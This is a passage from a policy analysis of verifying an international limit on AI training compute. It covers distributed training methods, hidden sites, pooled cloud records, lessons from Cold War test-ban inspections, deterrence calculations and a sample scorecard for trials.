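Software engineers also have to predict a low failure rate from a limited test. They run a program on a mix of tasks, called an operational profile, that resembles its expected use. A long series of runs without a failure puts an upper bound on the failure rate for that mix, just as a series of successful detections puts an upper bound on the miss rate.

A pilot can give a good estimate of how often false alarms would occur at a large site. The organisers can record how often large sites restart jobs, replace parts and run unusual programs, then reproduce that mix in the pilot. The estimate will hold for a large site as long as its honest work looks similar to the pilot's and its alarms don't arrive in bursts.

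The comparison between a pilot and a frontier-scale cluster does not hold for detection, because a cheating host looks for a disguise that works instead of picking one at random from a known mix.

Data centers also differ from one another more than copies of a program do. Kimpson and colleagues suggest listing the regular signals that each facility's hardware produces, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their detectors, so that the verifier doesn't mistake them for training. The verifier would have to draw up a new list for every site, and a host who knew the list could try to disguise its training as one of the listed signals.

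The invented site is ten times the size of a trial with 10,000 accelerators, and Prometheus was 76 times the size of such a trial in May. No pilot is likely to close that gap, even if it succeeds. The parties could treat the first months of inspections at a full-size site as another step in the trial, with recorded predictions and the same stopping rule, and keep their other safeguards in place until they have the results.

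## Could training spread over many sites escape what a single-site trial shows?

It could, at least in part. A host can train one model at several sites at once, and inspectors at any one site would see only a small job. By 2026 researchers had trained a model with 72 billion parameters this way over the internet. Published runs of this kind are still far smaller than the largest ordinary ones, but the main obstacle to larger ones is probably collecting enough chips, which is easier for a state than for volunteers.

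### Why training usually stays in one place

In ordinary data-parallel training, each group of accelerators holds a full copy of the model and works on different data. At every step, each group calculates a gradient, a list of changes to the weights that would reduce the model's errors on that group's data. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same changes, so the copies stay identical.

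A gradient contains one number for every weight. If a model has a trillion weights and each number takes two bytes, a group has to send 2 terabytes (TB), or 16 terabits, each step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the group needs a link of 1.6 terabits a second, about four times the speed of a standard data-center connection. Home internet is far too slow. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over 60-megabit connections would take about 5,000 years.

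### Training apart and merging

The sites need much less bandwidth if they exchange data less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a method that works like this:

1. All M sites start with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps on its own data and ends up with different weights, θₘ.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved, θ − θₘ.
4. The sites average these differences and use the result to update the shared weights.

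In its simplest form, the update is

θ_new = θ − α × (1/M) × Σ(θ − θₘ)

where α sets the size of the change. If α is 1, the new weights are just the average of all the sites' weights. DiLoCo also carries over part of the change from earlier merges, which produces better models than plain averaging. In the original experiments, eight workers did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

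The sites can also compress what they send. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) sent only the largest 1/64 of the changes and stored each value in two bits. Each update, including the positions of those values, was 146 times smaller than the full set of 32-bit numbers. The table applies these methods to the trillion-parameter model.

| Exchange of data | Sent by each site each time | Average sending speed |
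|---|---|---|
| Every 10-second step | 2 TB | 1.6 terabits a second |
| Every 100 steps | 2 TB | 16 gigabits a second |
| Every 500 steps | 2 TB | 3.2 gigabits a second |
| Every 30 steps, compressed | 27 GB | 0.7 gigabits a second |

These figures are averages. In the original DiLoCo, each merge causes a burst of traffic, but a later version sends different parts of the model at different times while training continues. A verifier who looks for regular bursts could therefore miss training that uses the later version.

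Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also describes a training method that doesn't require sites to stay synchronized. Once enough sites have sent updates, a central computer merges them, and late sites catch up afterwards. In simulations with 2.4 million failure-prone chips, splitting the chips into eight independent groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 80%. The real experiments used only about a thousand chips. Google designed the method to handle hardware failures, but it would also let a secret training run continue after inspectors shut down one of its sites.

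### How far has it got?

The table compares three of the largest models trained over the internet. The computation figures for the last two are estimates, based on six operations per parameter per token of training text. A dash means the works named here give no figure.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Sites at once | Time spent computing | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 | 82% | 6 × 10^22 |
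| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | – | – | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 | 94.5% | 4.8 × 10^23 |

Each Covenant-72B site had at least eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators, and anyone could join or leave. The sites trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates. Lidin and colleagues give a maximum upload speed of 110 megabits a second, but a compressed update of about 2 GB would take nearly two and a half minutes to send at that speed, so the real connections were probably faster.

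Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text. It did worse on some other tests, including one of everyday reasoning (75.9% to Llama's 80.4%). The two models were also trained on different data, so the comparison can't show how much spreading training over many sites reduces quality.

Time spent computing doesn't measure how much a model learns, because chips can be busy while the model learns less from each operation. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) measured how DiLoCo, a method for distributed training, performs at different scales. From those results, Epoch AI calculates that splitting a run between eight sites has the same effect as losing a third of the computation. Extending the trend suggests that a run across 10,000 sites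 would need six times as much computation as a central run to achieve the same result, though nobody has tested close to that many sites.

Epoch AI estimated that the largest of these runs used about a thousandth of the computation used for leading models in 2025. The network that trained Covenant-72B sustained about 9 × 10^17 FLOP a second. At that rate, it would take three and a half years to reach the invented agreement's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

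However, internet training has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen by 2030, mainly because the volunteer networks would struggle to collect enough chips. It estimates that the networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, based on earlier projects that pooled people's computers and on the money invested in Bitcoin mining. It doesn't expect bandwidth to be the limit any time soon.

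The volunteers' record is a poor guide to what a state could do, so it is less reassuring for an agreement between states. A government or a large company may already own the chips and can pay for better connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from runs that big companies split across their own data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* illustrates the second kind with a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. For owners of such sites, a 16-gigabit link would be a minor expense.

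### Thousands of hidden rooms

A state that wants to avoid inspection could spread training over small undeclared sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulates a host that has about two years to train and whose sites have ordinary 100-megabit internet connections. Each site has the computing power of at most 16 H100s, the largest size that one draft treaty would leave unregistered.

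| Computation, after losses from splitting the run | Hidden sites | Cost of hardware | Efficient central run that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column is lower for large runs because small sites don't have enough memory for a large model, so the host has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient.

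Splitting training across small sites is therefore a bad way to break the invented agreement. The run in the last row uses about 75,000 H100s, which at the invented site would reach 10^26 FLOP in 38 days and could train a much better model. But a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP would be easy to evade, and Rahman notes that large runs become much easier to split if the hidden sites can be bigger.

The estimates for large runs are uncertain. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 sites and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more sites. He also assumes the host has enough good training data. He thinks the broad conclusion is robust but the exact values above 10^26 are not.

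### What happens to the single-site results?

Some findings from a single-site trial still hold when training is split across many sites. Each site still does ordinary training on its own chips, so a check that recognises training on one accelerator should work just as well, but it is hard to decide what the result means.

Suppose a host has 20 declared sites, each as large as the invented one, and hides training on 500 accelerators at each. The 500 accelerators at any one site would need almost 16 years to reach the threshold, so inspectors there could reasonably report that the job was too small to matter. All 10,000 accelerators together would need 289 days, or about 520 if the loss from splitting the training follows Epoch AI's trend.

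Spreading training over many sites barely lowers the chance that random checks will find it. If inspectors make 30 perfect checks at each site, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10,000 accelerators. If the host put them all at one site, the chance would be 96%. But finding training on one chip doesn't prove a violation, because the agreement allows undeclared runs below 10^26 FLOP. The inspectors also have to show that the chip is part of a run above that limit.

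Other single-site results apply less well to distributed training. A building's power meter is even more likely to miss a load that is 0.5% of the building's total than one that is 5%. The host can also use undeclared sites, which a pilot at a declared site doesn't cover. Detecting the run may not stop it, either. If inspectors close one of 20 equal sites, the other 19 can continue with 95% of the chips, so Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time.

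Spreading training over many sites also makes limits on link speed much less effective. A proposed American rule, described by Rahman, would have required companies to report clusters about as powerful as the invented site if their connections were faster than 300 gigabits a second. The rule would cover ordinary training of the trillion-parameter model, but sites that merged results every hundred steps could use 16-gigabit links and not count as one cluster.

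A much tighter bandwidth cap could still work. In Rahman's simulation, the hardware for a 10^25 run costs $13 million with one-gigabit connections and $31 million at 100 megabits, but $2.8 billion at 10 megabits. A verifier might enforce such a cap at a declared site by monitoring its cables, but the host of an undeclared site can buy a normal internet connection.

### Can pooled records expose a split run?

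Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that regulators can catch split runs if cloud providers share their records. They compare the tactic to dividing a large bank transaction into smaller ones to avoid a reporting rule. Their method has four steps:

1. Each provider identifies its customers and records the computation, speed and network bandwidth of their jobs.
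2. It labels a job "training" if the customer declares it as training or if all three measurements exceed set limits. If only one or two do, it labels the job "potentially training".
3. A central body adds up each customer's suspicious jobs, including jobs that follow one another and parallel jobs that exchange a lot of data.
4. If the total is too large or too fast, inspectors investigate.

The core of the argument is strong, because a customer can add fake work to disguise a job but can't remove the computation that training requires. Pooling should also work well against someone who trains a model for a month with one provider and then moves it to another, as long as both providers know who the customer is.

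Rahman and Tajdari object that the defence fails if customers can disguise training from the provider's classifier. Disguise is less of a problem for large jobs, because Seferis and Fist would flag any job that uses enough computation, whatever it looks like. This would cause many false alarms. They suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP for each job when the legal threshold is 10^26, and a genuine chatbot service on 5,000 of the invented site's accelerators would pass that limit in six days. Seferis and Fist think a few extra inspections are acceptable, but every large inference service would need one.

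Small jobs are harder to catch. A site with 16 accelerators like those at the invented site would perform only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in two years. Its computation alone would never attract attention, though a fast link between its servers might.

The limit on data exchange also looks unreliable. Seferis and Fist would set it by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the number of training steps, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude for safety. For the trillion-parameter model and 200,000 steps, ordinary training would send 400,000 TB, so a limit 1,000 times lower would be 400 TB. Merging every 30 steps with Covenant-72B's compression would send only about 180 TB and stay under that limit. A limit of 40 TB would catch it, but an honest company could reach 40 TB by copying a 2 TB model to another site 20 times.

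Seferis and Fist also expect the exchanges to come at regular intervals. That argument is weaker now that sites can merge at different times, and Rahman points out that a host could also add random delays or route the traffic through other computers. Seferis and Fist doubted that this kind of training would scale because the experiments they knew of used four servers and models of up to a billion parameters, but Covenant-72B has weakened that argument. They acknowledge that their verification method would fail if sites could train together while exchanging almost no data.

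Reinforcement learning creates another gap in what a single-site trial can show. To train INTELLECT-2, more than 800 computers generated attempts at tasks, and a smaller group used those attempts to update the model. Generating the attempts took about four times as much computation as updating the model. A perfect classifier would correctly label the work at most of these sites as inference, even though all of them were helping to train a model.

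The method relies above all on honest hosts. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten companies can provide enough computing for a frontier run and that they will report their customers. Like the chips' built-in counters, this reporting fails if the provider is helping the suspected state, so the verifier would need to collect the records itself, and an undeclared site would have no shared records to collect.

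### Running a trial at several sites

A useful first trial could have four sites with 100 accelerators each. At the H100 rental price used earlier, a month of computation would cost about $790,000. The organisers would sometimes split one hidden run across all four sites, and sometimes run four small, unrelated training jobs that look similar. The inspectors would have to say which of the two was happening.

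The inspectors should first reach a verdict at each site without seeing the other sites' data, and then try again with pooled records of job times, chip numbers, customers and network traffic. Comparing the two sets of verdicts would show how much pooling helps.

The organisers also need a rule for combining results from different sites. Suppose the check at each site has a 60% chance of flagging its part of a split run and a 5% chance of flagging honest work.

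| Rule for opening a case | Split runs detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| At least one site raises a flag | 97% | 19% |
| At least two sites raise flags | 82% | 1.4% |

Applying a single-site result to many sites assumes that the sites' errors are independent, so the trial should measure how often one disguise works at several sites at once. Analysts should also repeat the leakage tests on the pooled records, which could reveal a country's total computing capacity even when no single site's records do.

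Some inspections should take place at all four sites on the same day and others one site at a time. If the host can move a job before the inspectors reach the next site, the one-at-a-time inspections will find fewer violations. The organisers should also shut one site down during a hidden run and measure how much the run slows.

The organisers can vary the traffic between sites by changing how often the sites merge their updates, how much they compress them and whether they send them in bursts. They should mix in honest traffic such as backups and copies of finished models. The organisers should then report the smallest data flow that inspectors can still recognise as training, and how often inspectors mistake an honest flow for training.

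A test of bandwidth caps has to account for model size. A 10-billion-parameter model sends a hundredth as much data at each merge as a trillion-parameter one. Even if the smaller model trains well under a cap of one gigabit a second, the larger one might not.

### How small a hidden site is worth finding?

The next table gives a rough answer for a host that wants to reach 10^26 FLOP in a year. It uses the invented site's accelerators and Epoch AI's trend for the loss from splitting a run. The last column shows how likely the verifier must be to find any given site to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, if the searches are independent.

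| Accelerators per hidden site | Sites needed | Total accelerators | Required chance of finding each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,230 | 35,600 | 0.13% |
| 100 | 229 | 22,900 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 13 | 13,100 | 21% |
| 5,000 | 2 | 9,100 | 78% |

The table leaves out slow connections and limited memory, so it understates the difficulty of training across very small sites. Even with those favorable assumptions, a host using such sites needs a huge number of rooms, and people to install and repair the equipment in each of them. Any of those people might report it. A host using sites with 1,000 accelerators needs far fewer accomplices, but each site would draw roughly 750 kilowatts, compared with 12 for a site with 16 accelerators.

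The verifier should worry about any size of site for which its actual chance of finding one is below the figure in the last column. Organisers could estimate that chance by setting up hidden sites, or equipment that draws the same power, and asking a separate team to find them from electricity use, purchases and tips. A dozen staged sites could show whether the team finds more than a fifth of the larger ones, but that is too few to measure a chance of 0.13%.

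For the smallest sites, testing the chip records makes more sense. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes locating a very large share of existing AI chips when an agreement begins, which would leave few for secret networks. Organisers could remove some chips from a trial register and see whether auditors notice they are missing by checking sales and shipping records. The removed chips should include older ones, since a training run split across sites can combine different types.

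The parties could also make smaller sites register. Rahman would add a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s, because some older chips have a lot of memory for their computing power. He estimates that this would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 run by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Ordinary workstations would stay exempt. But Barnett warns that lowering the size limit makes tracking harder and more intrusive. A trial should therefore include a few small honest sites, such as university laboratories, and record how much work registration and inspection create for them.

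## Who decides which results are good enough?

The parties to an agreement have to decide which results are good enough. A trial can show that inspectors find nine in ten hidden training runs, but whether that is enough depends on how much harm the missed run could do and what the parties will give up to find it. Governments have often argued about such political judgments as if they were technical ones.

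### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors. They asked for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. He often said that any more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

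As Daley notes in War on the Rocks, neither number came from a technical expert. The Americans had suggested 20 inspections in 1960, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*. In February 1963, ACDA director William Foster told CIA director John McCone that US policy was ten but that he would accept six, as recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Better seismology probably justified some of this reduction, but it didn't establish a single right number. At a meeting with President Kennedy later that month, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought that six, or eight to ten, would be enough to prevent a significant test, as McCone noted in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963).

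A rough calculation shows how much the difference mattered. McNamara expected about 60 suspicious events a year. An American weapons laboratory thought it needed at least six tests to turn an experimental fusion device into a weapon of limited effectiveness, so the calculation assumes that six of the 60 events were tests. It also assumes that inspectors chose events at random and recognised every test they visited. The last column also assumes that intelligence ruled out half of the events, as Foster thought it might.

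| Inspections a year | Chance of finding a test among 60 events | Chance among 30 events |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 50% |
| 7 | 54% | 83% |
| 10 | 68% | 93% |

More inspections clearly help, but there is no seismological reason to call 54% enough and 28% too little. Three inspections backed by good intelligence would have been nearly as useful as seven without it. McCone was more pessimistic and thought the Soviets could escape detection altogether by spreading a series of tests over several places.

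In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, suggested a way around the dispute. He pointed out that about three quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, two remote areas with few military secrets. The United States could accept three inspections for the whole country and add two that it could use only in the Kuriles. He thought this would deter cheating about as well as five that could be used anywhere. An AI agreement could copy the idea if most unexplained alarms came from buildings with few secrets, such as data halls that only serve commercial chatbots.

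The compromise failed, and in July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The dispute over how well to verify a limit on underground tests ended with a treaty that did not cover them.

### What counts as effective?

American officials later argued about whether verification had to be "adequate" or "effective". In a paper for a mock Senate hearing, preserved in the CIA's *SALT II* (1979), Milburn and Watman called verification adequate if the chance of timely discovery was high enough to deter a significant violation. They calculated that if the United States had a 50% chance of noticing each of four stages in a secret weapons programme, only 6% of programmes would escape detection. The calculation assumes that the four chances are independent.

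The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" verification with "effective" verification, a standard it considered stricter and that put more emphasis on on-site inspection. Dewey (1987) defended the change in *The Verification Issue*, arguing that the mere possibility of detection had not deterred Soviet violations and that detecting one did not guarantee a firm response. He wrote that American intelligence took about 18 months to notice a large radar at Krasnoyarsk because nobody knew to look for it there.

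In a 1987 speech included in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), the arms control adviser Paul Nitze defined "effective" verification as the ability to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. This standard fell well short of certainty, and Nitze admitted that the Soviets might hide a few missiles under the new treaty on intermediate-range weapons. Only inspections at any time and place offered any hope of ruling that out, and the United States did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on American soil.

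Nitze thought a few hidden missiles would do little harm, because the Soviets couldn't test them, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the Americans noticing. His argument applies poorly to AI, because a host could keep using a secretly trained model on a few chips long after the visible work had ended.

The standard also has to last. Inspections under the missile treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty specified, and The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that this left the treaty vulnerable. The United States became aware of a Russian violation after 2010.

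Officials can raise the standard in order to kill an agreement. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* says President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed banning missiles with several independently aimed warheads. His chief negotiator thought Nixon must have known the Soviets would probably refuse. Officials may also pressure the people who do the measuring. A newspaper article in the CIA file, citing unnamed sources, reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his estimate of the Soviet missile force during the debate over the treaty. Whether or not that report was accurate, the people who measure a trial's results shouldn't work for anyone who needs a particular answer.

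### When does cheating stop paying?

If the purpose of verification is deterrence, the parties can calculate the detection probability they need. Let p be the chance that the verifier catches a violation in time, L the host's loss if that happens, and G the host's gain if it doesn't. Cheating does not pay when

pL > (1 − p)G

or, rearranged,

p > G / (G + L)

Suppose a secret training run at the invented site would be worth $10 billion to the host, and getting caught would cost it $40 billion. To deter the host, the probability of detection has to exceed 20%. If the host instead thinks the model would give it a lasting military lead worth $360 billion, and the penalty is the same, the probability has to exceed 90%. If the host hides a twentieth of the site and checks are perfect, inspectors need 5 random checks in the first case and 45 in the second.

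The required probability rises further under less favourable assumptions.

| Assumption | Gain of $10 billion | Gain of $360 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier punishes every detected violation and no honest host | 20% | 90% |
| An honest host has a 10% chance of suffering the same penalty | 28% | 91% |
| The other parties punish only half of the violations they detect | 40% | Impossible |
| The host keeps the gain even when caught | 25% | Impossible |

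False accusations weaken deterrence because a host that expects punishment anyway has less reason to comply. Weak enforcement reduces deterrence more, which supports Dewey's point about firm responses. The last row matters for AI because other states may be unable to verify that a host has deleted every copy of a forbidden model. In the cases marked "impossible" in the table, better detectors can't deter the host, and the parties would need a heavier penalty or a way to stop the run before it finishes.

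A trial can help to estimate p, but not G or L. Deterrence also depends on the host's own estimate of p, so a good published score will not deter a host that has privately found a disguise that works.

### Ready devices and an unready regime

Engineers often rate new equipment by its technology readiness level, on a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA developed for space hardware. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principle. At level 4, the main parts work together in a laboratory, and at level 6 a prototype works in a realistic environment. Equipment reaches level 9 when it has done its job in normal operation.

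A rating applies to a device used for a particular task. An ordinary power meter is at level 9 for billing customers, but a meter used to detect concealed training may be closer to level 4. The scale also doesn't measure how well a device resists a host who studies it for weaknesses.

Even if every device reached level 9, the regime as a whole might still fail. Suppose network taps record evidence of a violation 98% of the time, analysts recognise it 90% of the time, officials reject the host's false explanation 85% of the time, and governments reach a finding by the deadline 80% of the time. If each figure applies to the cases that passed the previous stage, only 60% of violations lead to a timely finding. Perfect taps would raise that to 61%. In the UK–Norway exercise of 2010, the seals were sound, but the two sides lost sight of them.

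### Start now, wait or refuse?

Some people want to use coarse methods soon because, without any means of checking, each state has reason to assume that the others are cheating, and to cheat as well. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes voluntary pilots in working data centers as a next step. It suggests that Australia could help, since it has no frontier AI companies of its own to favour and less use for a rival's secrets. It concedes that China is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral.

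The case for starting early is strongest when the agreement requires little of states. Daley considers one in which states would declare large training runs but could continue them. If inspectors missed a run, the other side would have less warning, but it wouldn't have stopped its own work.

Others would wait for high assurance because a weak regime can give false comfort. McCone made this argument in 1963, when he warned that a test ban would stop American weapons development without guaranteeing that the Soviets would stop too. An honest state could end up worse off than with no agreement, especially if reassuring pilot results led it to cut back its own intelligence gathering. But it isn't clear when the waiting would end. Daley warns that domestic opponents can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance.

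A third group rejects intrusive trials because it values its secrets more than the assurance. The Soviets had good reason to think this way in 1955, when President Eisenhower proposed that each side let the other's aircraft photograph its territory. According to SIPRI, the United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces and was held back mainly by poor information about where to aim them. American companies also had secrets to protect. William Colby, a former CIA director, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would like Soviet colonels walking through its secret workshops.

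This is a strong objection to opening sensitive sites, but a weaker one to a trial at a commercial site with planted secrets. Even there, the inspectors would learn how data centers work and where to look next time. A state that is ahead in AI may also object to the assurance itself, because warning its rivals could shrink its lead.

Much of this disagreement comes from different estimates of G, L and the value of secrets. A government that thinks 20% detection is enough can reasonably start with coarse methods. One that needs 90% can't rely on them yet, though it could still take part in a pilot. Before the trial, each government could tell a trusted third party the lowest detection probability and the highest leakage it would accept. The curve of detection against leakage would show whether any level of access met every government's limits. If none did, a government would have a better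 reason to refuse than general suspicion.

### Criteria already proposed

Several proposals could help organisers decide what to measure. Daley, for example, considers filterability and also asks what the verifier must observe, who must reveal it, what else they would disclose in the process, and whether detection would come soon enough to be useful.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) gives five tests for policy on automated AI research, three of which suit a verification trial. A policy should cost little even if the feared risks prove unlikely, it should not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and it should not create a regulator that others could easily misuse. A pilot could put cautious companies at a disadvantage if they were the only volunteers and paid for the downtime themselves.

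Prizes will make such criteria more important. The Institute for Progress recommends that government and industry form a consortium to build and test verification technology, with shared test sites and prize competitions funded by philanthropists. In October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, listed a $5–20 million prize from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, for helping AI companies inspect each other.

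People competing for a prize will build whatever the judges reward. If judges scored only detection, an entrant could win with a system that copied every log in the building, so judges should use the same test to score how much confidential information each system leaks. They should also consider what happens when neither side can sue, because a system that works between two companies under the same courts may still fail between rival states.

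### A sample scorecard

The scorecard below is for the invented site, where a hidden run uses a tenth of the accelerators. The pass marks are illustrative, and the parties would have to choose their own.

| Measure | Unit | Evidence required | Illustrative pass mark | Can other scores offset a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Probability of a finding by day 229 | 60 varied, blinded seeded violations, plus the sampling plan and measured delays | 90%, using the lower 95% bound for each check | No |
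| Resistance to evasion | Hidden runs that escape | An opposing team with $2 million, four months and a copy of the system | None | No |
| Genuine readings | Staged tampering that the verifier notices | 60 varied attempts by people playing the host | 54 of 60 | No |
| Wrongful accusations | Honest cases that end in an accusation | 60 unusual but permitted cases | None of 60 | No |
| Leakage | Share of planted secrets recovered, above guessing | Skilled analysts with everything the inspectors took away, and a comparison team without it | 10% overall, with no weights or military jobs exposed | Not for weights or military jobs |
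| Time from alarm to finding | Days | 20 cases with an unhelpful host | 18 of 20 within 60 days | Yes, if alarms come early enough |
| Alarms that need a person | Alarms a day at the whole site | At least 30,000 accelerator-days of varied honest work | 10 | Yes, with more staff |
| Host burden | Share of computation lost | A real synchronised training run, with the required settings on and off | 3% | Yes, with compensation |
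| Inspection cost | Dollars per site per year | Itemised accounts, without one-time trial costs | $10 million | Yes, with a larger budget |

For the detection row, suppose inspectors recognise 54 of the 60 seeded violations. The organisers can then be 95% confident that inspectors have at least an 80% chance of recognising a violation like these in a single check. If the inspectors completed 28 random checks early enough to leave time for a finding, they would have a 90% chance of catching the hidden run.

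The organisers shouldn't average the scorecard's rows. Inspectors who did no inspections would leak nothing, accuse nobody and put no burden on the host, so they would pass most rows without finding a violation. Inspectors who accused every host would detect every violation, so a high detection score can't make up for wrongful accusations. The detection score also means little if the readings may be fake. Leaks are more serious than lost computation, which the host can be compensated for, because a stolen model can't be made secret again.

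Even if the parties sign the pass marks before the trial, a government could change its mind afterwards, for example if relations with the other side worsen or a new model raises the stakes. It should then publish the old mark, the new one and its reason, so that the others can tell a changed judgment from an excuse. The marks should also have an expiry date, after which the parties retest the methods on current chips and disguises.
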